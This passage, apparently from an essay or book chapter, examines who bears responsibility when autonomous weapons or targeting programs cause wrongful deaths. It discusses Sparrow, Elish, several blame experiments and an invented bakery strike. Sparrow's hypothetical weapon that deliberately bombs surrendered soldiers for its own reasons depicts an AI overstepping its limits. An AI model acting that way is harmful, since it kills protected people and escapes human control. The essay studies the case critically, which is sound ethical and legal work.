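If Central Command's staff did expect Maven to notice stale records, each person involved could say that he had relied on somebody or something else. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible. He imagines a weapon that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs a column of surrendered soldiers for reasons of its own.

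Sparrow argues against holding the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible. The programmers may have disclosed the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what it will do after learning from experience. Holding them responsible would be like blaming parents for the acts of grown children. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because his orders did not determine the machine's choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

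The argument depends on unpredictability being an excuse. Suppose a weapon has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle each time a commander activates it, and he activates it 50 times. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. He cannot know which activation will hit a civilian vehicle, but he can foresee that at least one probably will, and he can decide whether the purpose justifies that risk.

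Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon can be distributed, as it already is for human soldiers. Commanders decide where and under what limits the weapon operates, and developers are responsible for how they built it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared such weapons with bridges and medicines. They argued that society should set a tolerable failure rate, and that the makers are to blame if the weapon does worse. If it meets the standard and still kills the wrong person, nobody may be to blame, but they do not think this makes its use wrong.

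Their comparison is weaker for the civilians at risk, who did not choose the weapon and do not benefit from it as patients do from a medicine. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even if no one proves fault. This would give victims a remedy without identifying who made the decision, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

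Sparrow imagines a weapon that acts on its own reasons, but blame can become hard to place for the weapons discussed in these replies even if they do not. For the Patriot and Maven, the difficulty comes mostly from how people divide the work. A force can reduce this difficulty by recording who set each limit and who accepted each known defect.

### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, worried more that blame would fall on the wrong person than that it would disappear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the damage to the operator's reputation protects the technology and its makers.

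One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they seldom did so, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that accounts stressing pilot error pay too little attention to the automation that had left the pilots unprepared.

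Her warning does not excuse every operator. A drone pilot who sees children and fires anyway has made her own choice. An investigator can test for a crumple zone by asking whether the operator had enough time, information and training to use the control she formally held. If not, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who gave her the job under those conditions.

### Experiments on dividing blame

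The public does not seem to share Sparrow's conclusion that nobody is responsible. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh asked Americans about military operations that went wrong. When an autonomous weapon was involved, they still held political and military leaders responsible, but also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Germany and Japan a version of Sparrow's story. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that public pressure will hold commanders to account. The two studies are compatible, since people can still hold a leader responsible while considering him less guilty than they would have without the machine.

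Driving experiments come closer to Elish's concern. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in cars that a person and a computer controlled jointly. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. If both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would, and blamed the driver more than the machine. An officer who approves a faulty recommendation is in much the same position as that driver.

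The chain of command also affects people's judgements. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked participants about an attack on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child, in which a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to strike. More than 80 per cent of the participants who were willing to judge the machines thought each of the three should launch the missile. But whether the attack went ahead affected blame for the human differently from blame for the machines, and the researchers suspected that participants saw only the human as part of a military hierarchy.

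All these participants read short stories about strangers. None had to interview a witness or end a colleague's career, so the results are better evidence of what the public may accept than of what an inquiry will find.

### Dividing responsibility for one strike

In an invented case, a program recommends attacking a building it identifies as a drone workshop, with a confidence score of 0.94. The building is a bakery, and a missile kills six people queuing outside.

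The table compares three views. On the individual-fault view, which is close to criminal and disciplinary law, each person answers for what he or she knew or should have known. The gap view extends Sparrow's argument to a program that only recommends, but the argument is weaker in that case because a person approved the attack. The shared view follows Schulzke and assigns more responsibility to the people who set the conditions. It risks leaving everyone with a share too small to matter, so an inquiry that adopts it should still name each person's decision.

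| Role | Authority | Knowledge | Individual fault | Gap view | Shared view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Set a target of 200 attacks a day | Knew that each review would last about two minutes | Discipline if this prevented feasible checks; a crime only with a guilty state of mind | Answers for using the program, not for its error | A large share |
| Approving commander | Could approve or reject | Saw the score and the file | Little or none if reliance was reasonable | Only partly responsible, because he could not examine the program's reasoning | A substantial share, for accepting the risk |
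| Analyst | None over the attack | Saw bread deliveries and logged them in a separate system | Discipline if she had a duty to warn the targeting staff | Answers for her own omission | A small share; more for whoever kept the systems separate |
| Legal adviser | Advice only | Saw the same file as the commander | None without a reason to doubt it | None for the program's error | A small share if he never asked for independent evidence |
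| Missile operator | Could divert the missile until ten seconds before impact | Saw the queue 30 seconds before impact | Discipline, or a crime if he recognised civilians and chose not to divert | Answers for failing to divert | Depends on his training and the 20 seconds he had |
| Supplier's engineers | None over the attack | Knew that the program confused bakeries with workshops, and told the buyer | Little if the warning was clear | Not for errors they could not predict, but they knew of this one | A share for selling it with the defect |
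| Procurement officer | Accepted the program for use | Received the warning and did not pass it on | Discipline for neglect of duty | Answers for withholding the warning | A large share |
| State | Fielded the force and the program | Its officials held all the facts between them | Owes reparation if the attack broke international law | The same, but payment does not supply a guilty person | The same; Crootof would not require proof of fault |
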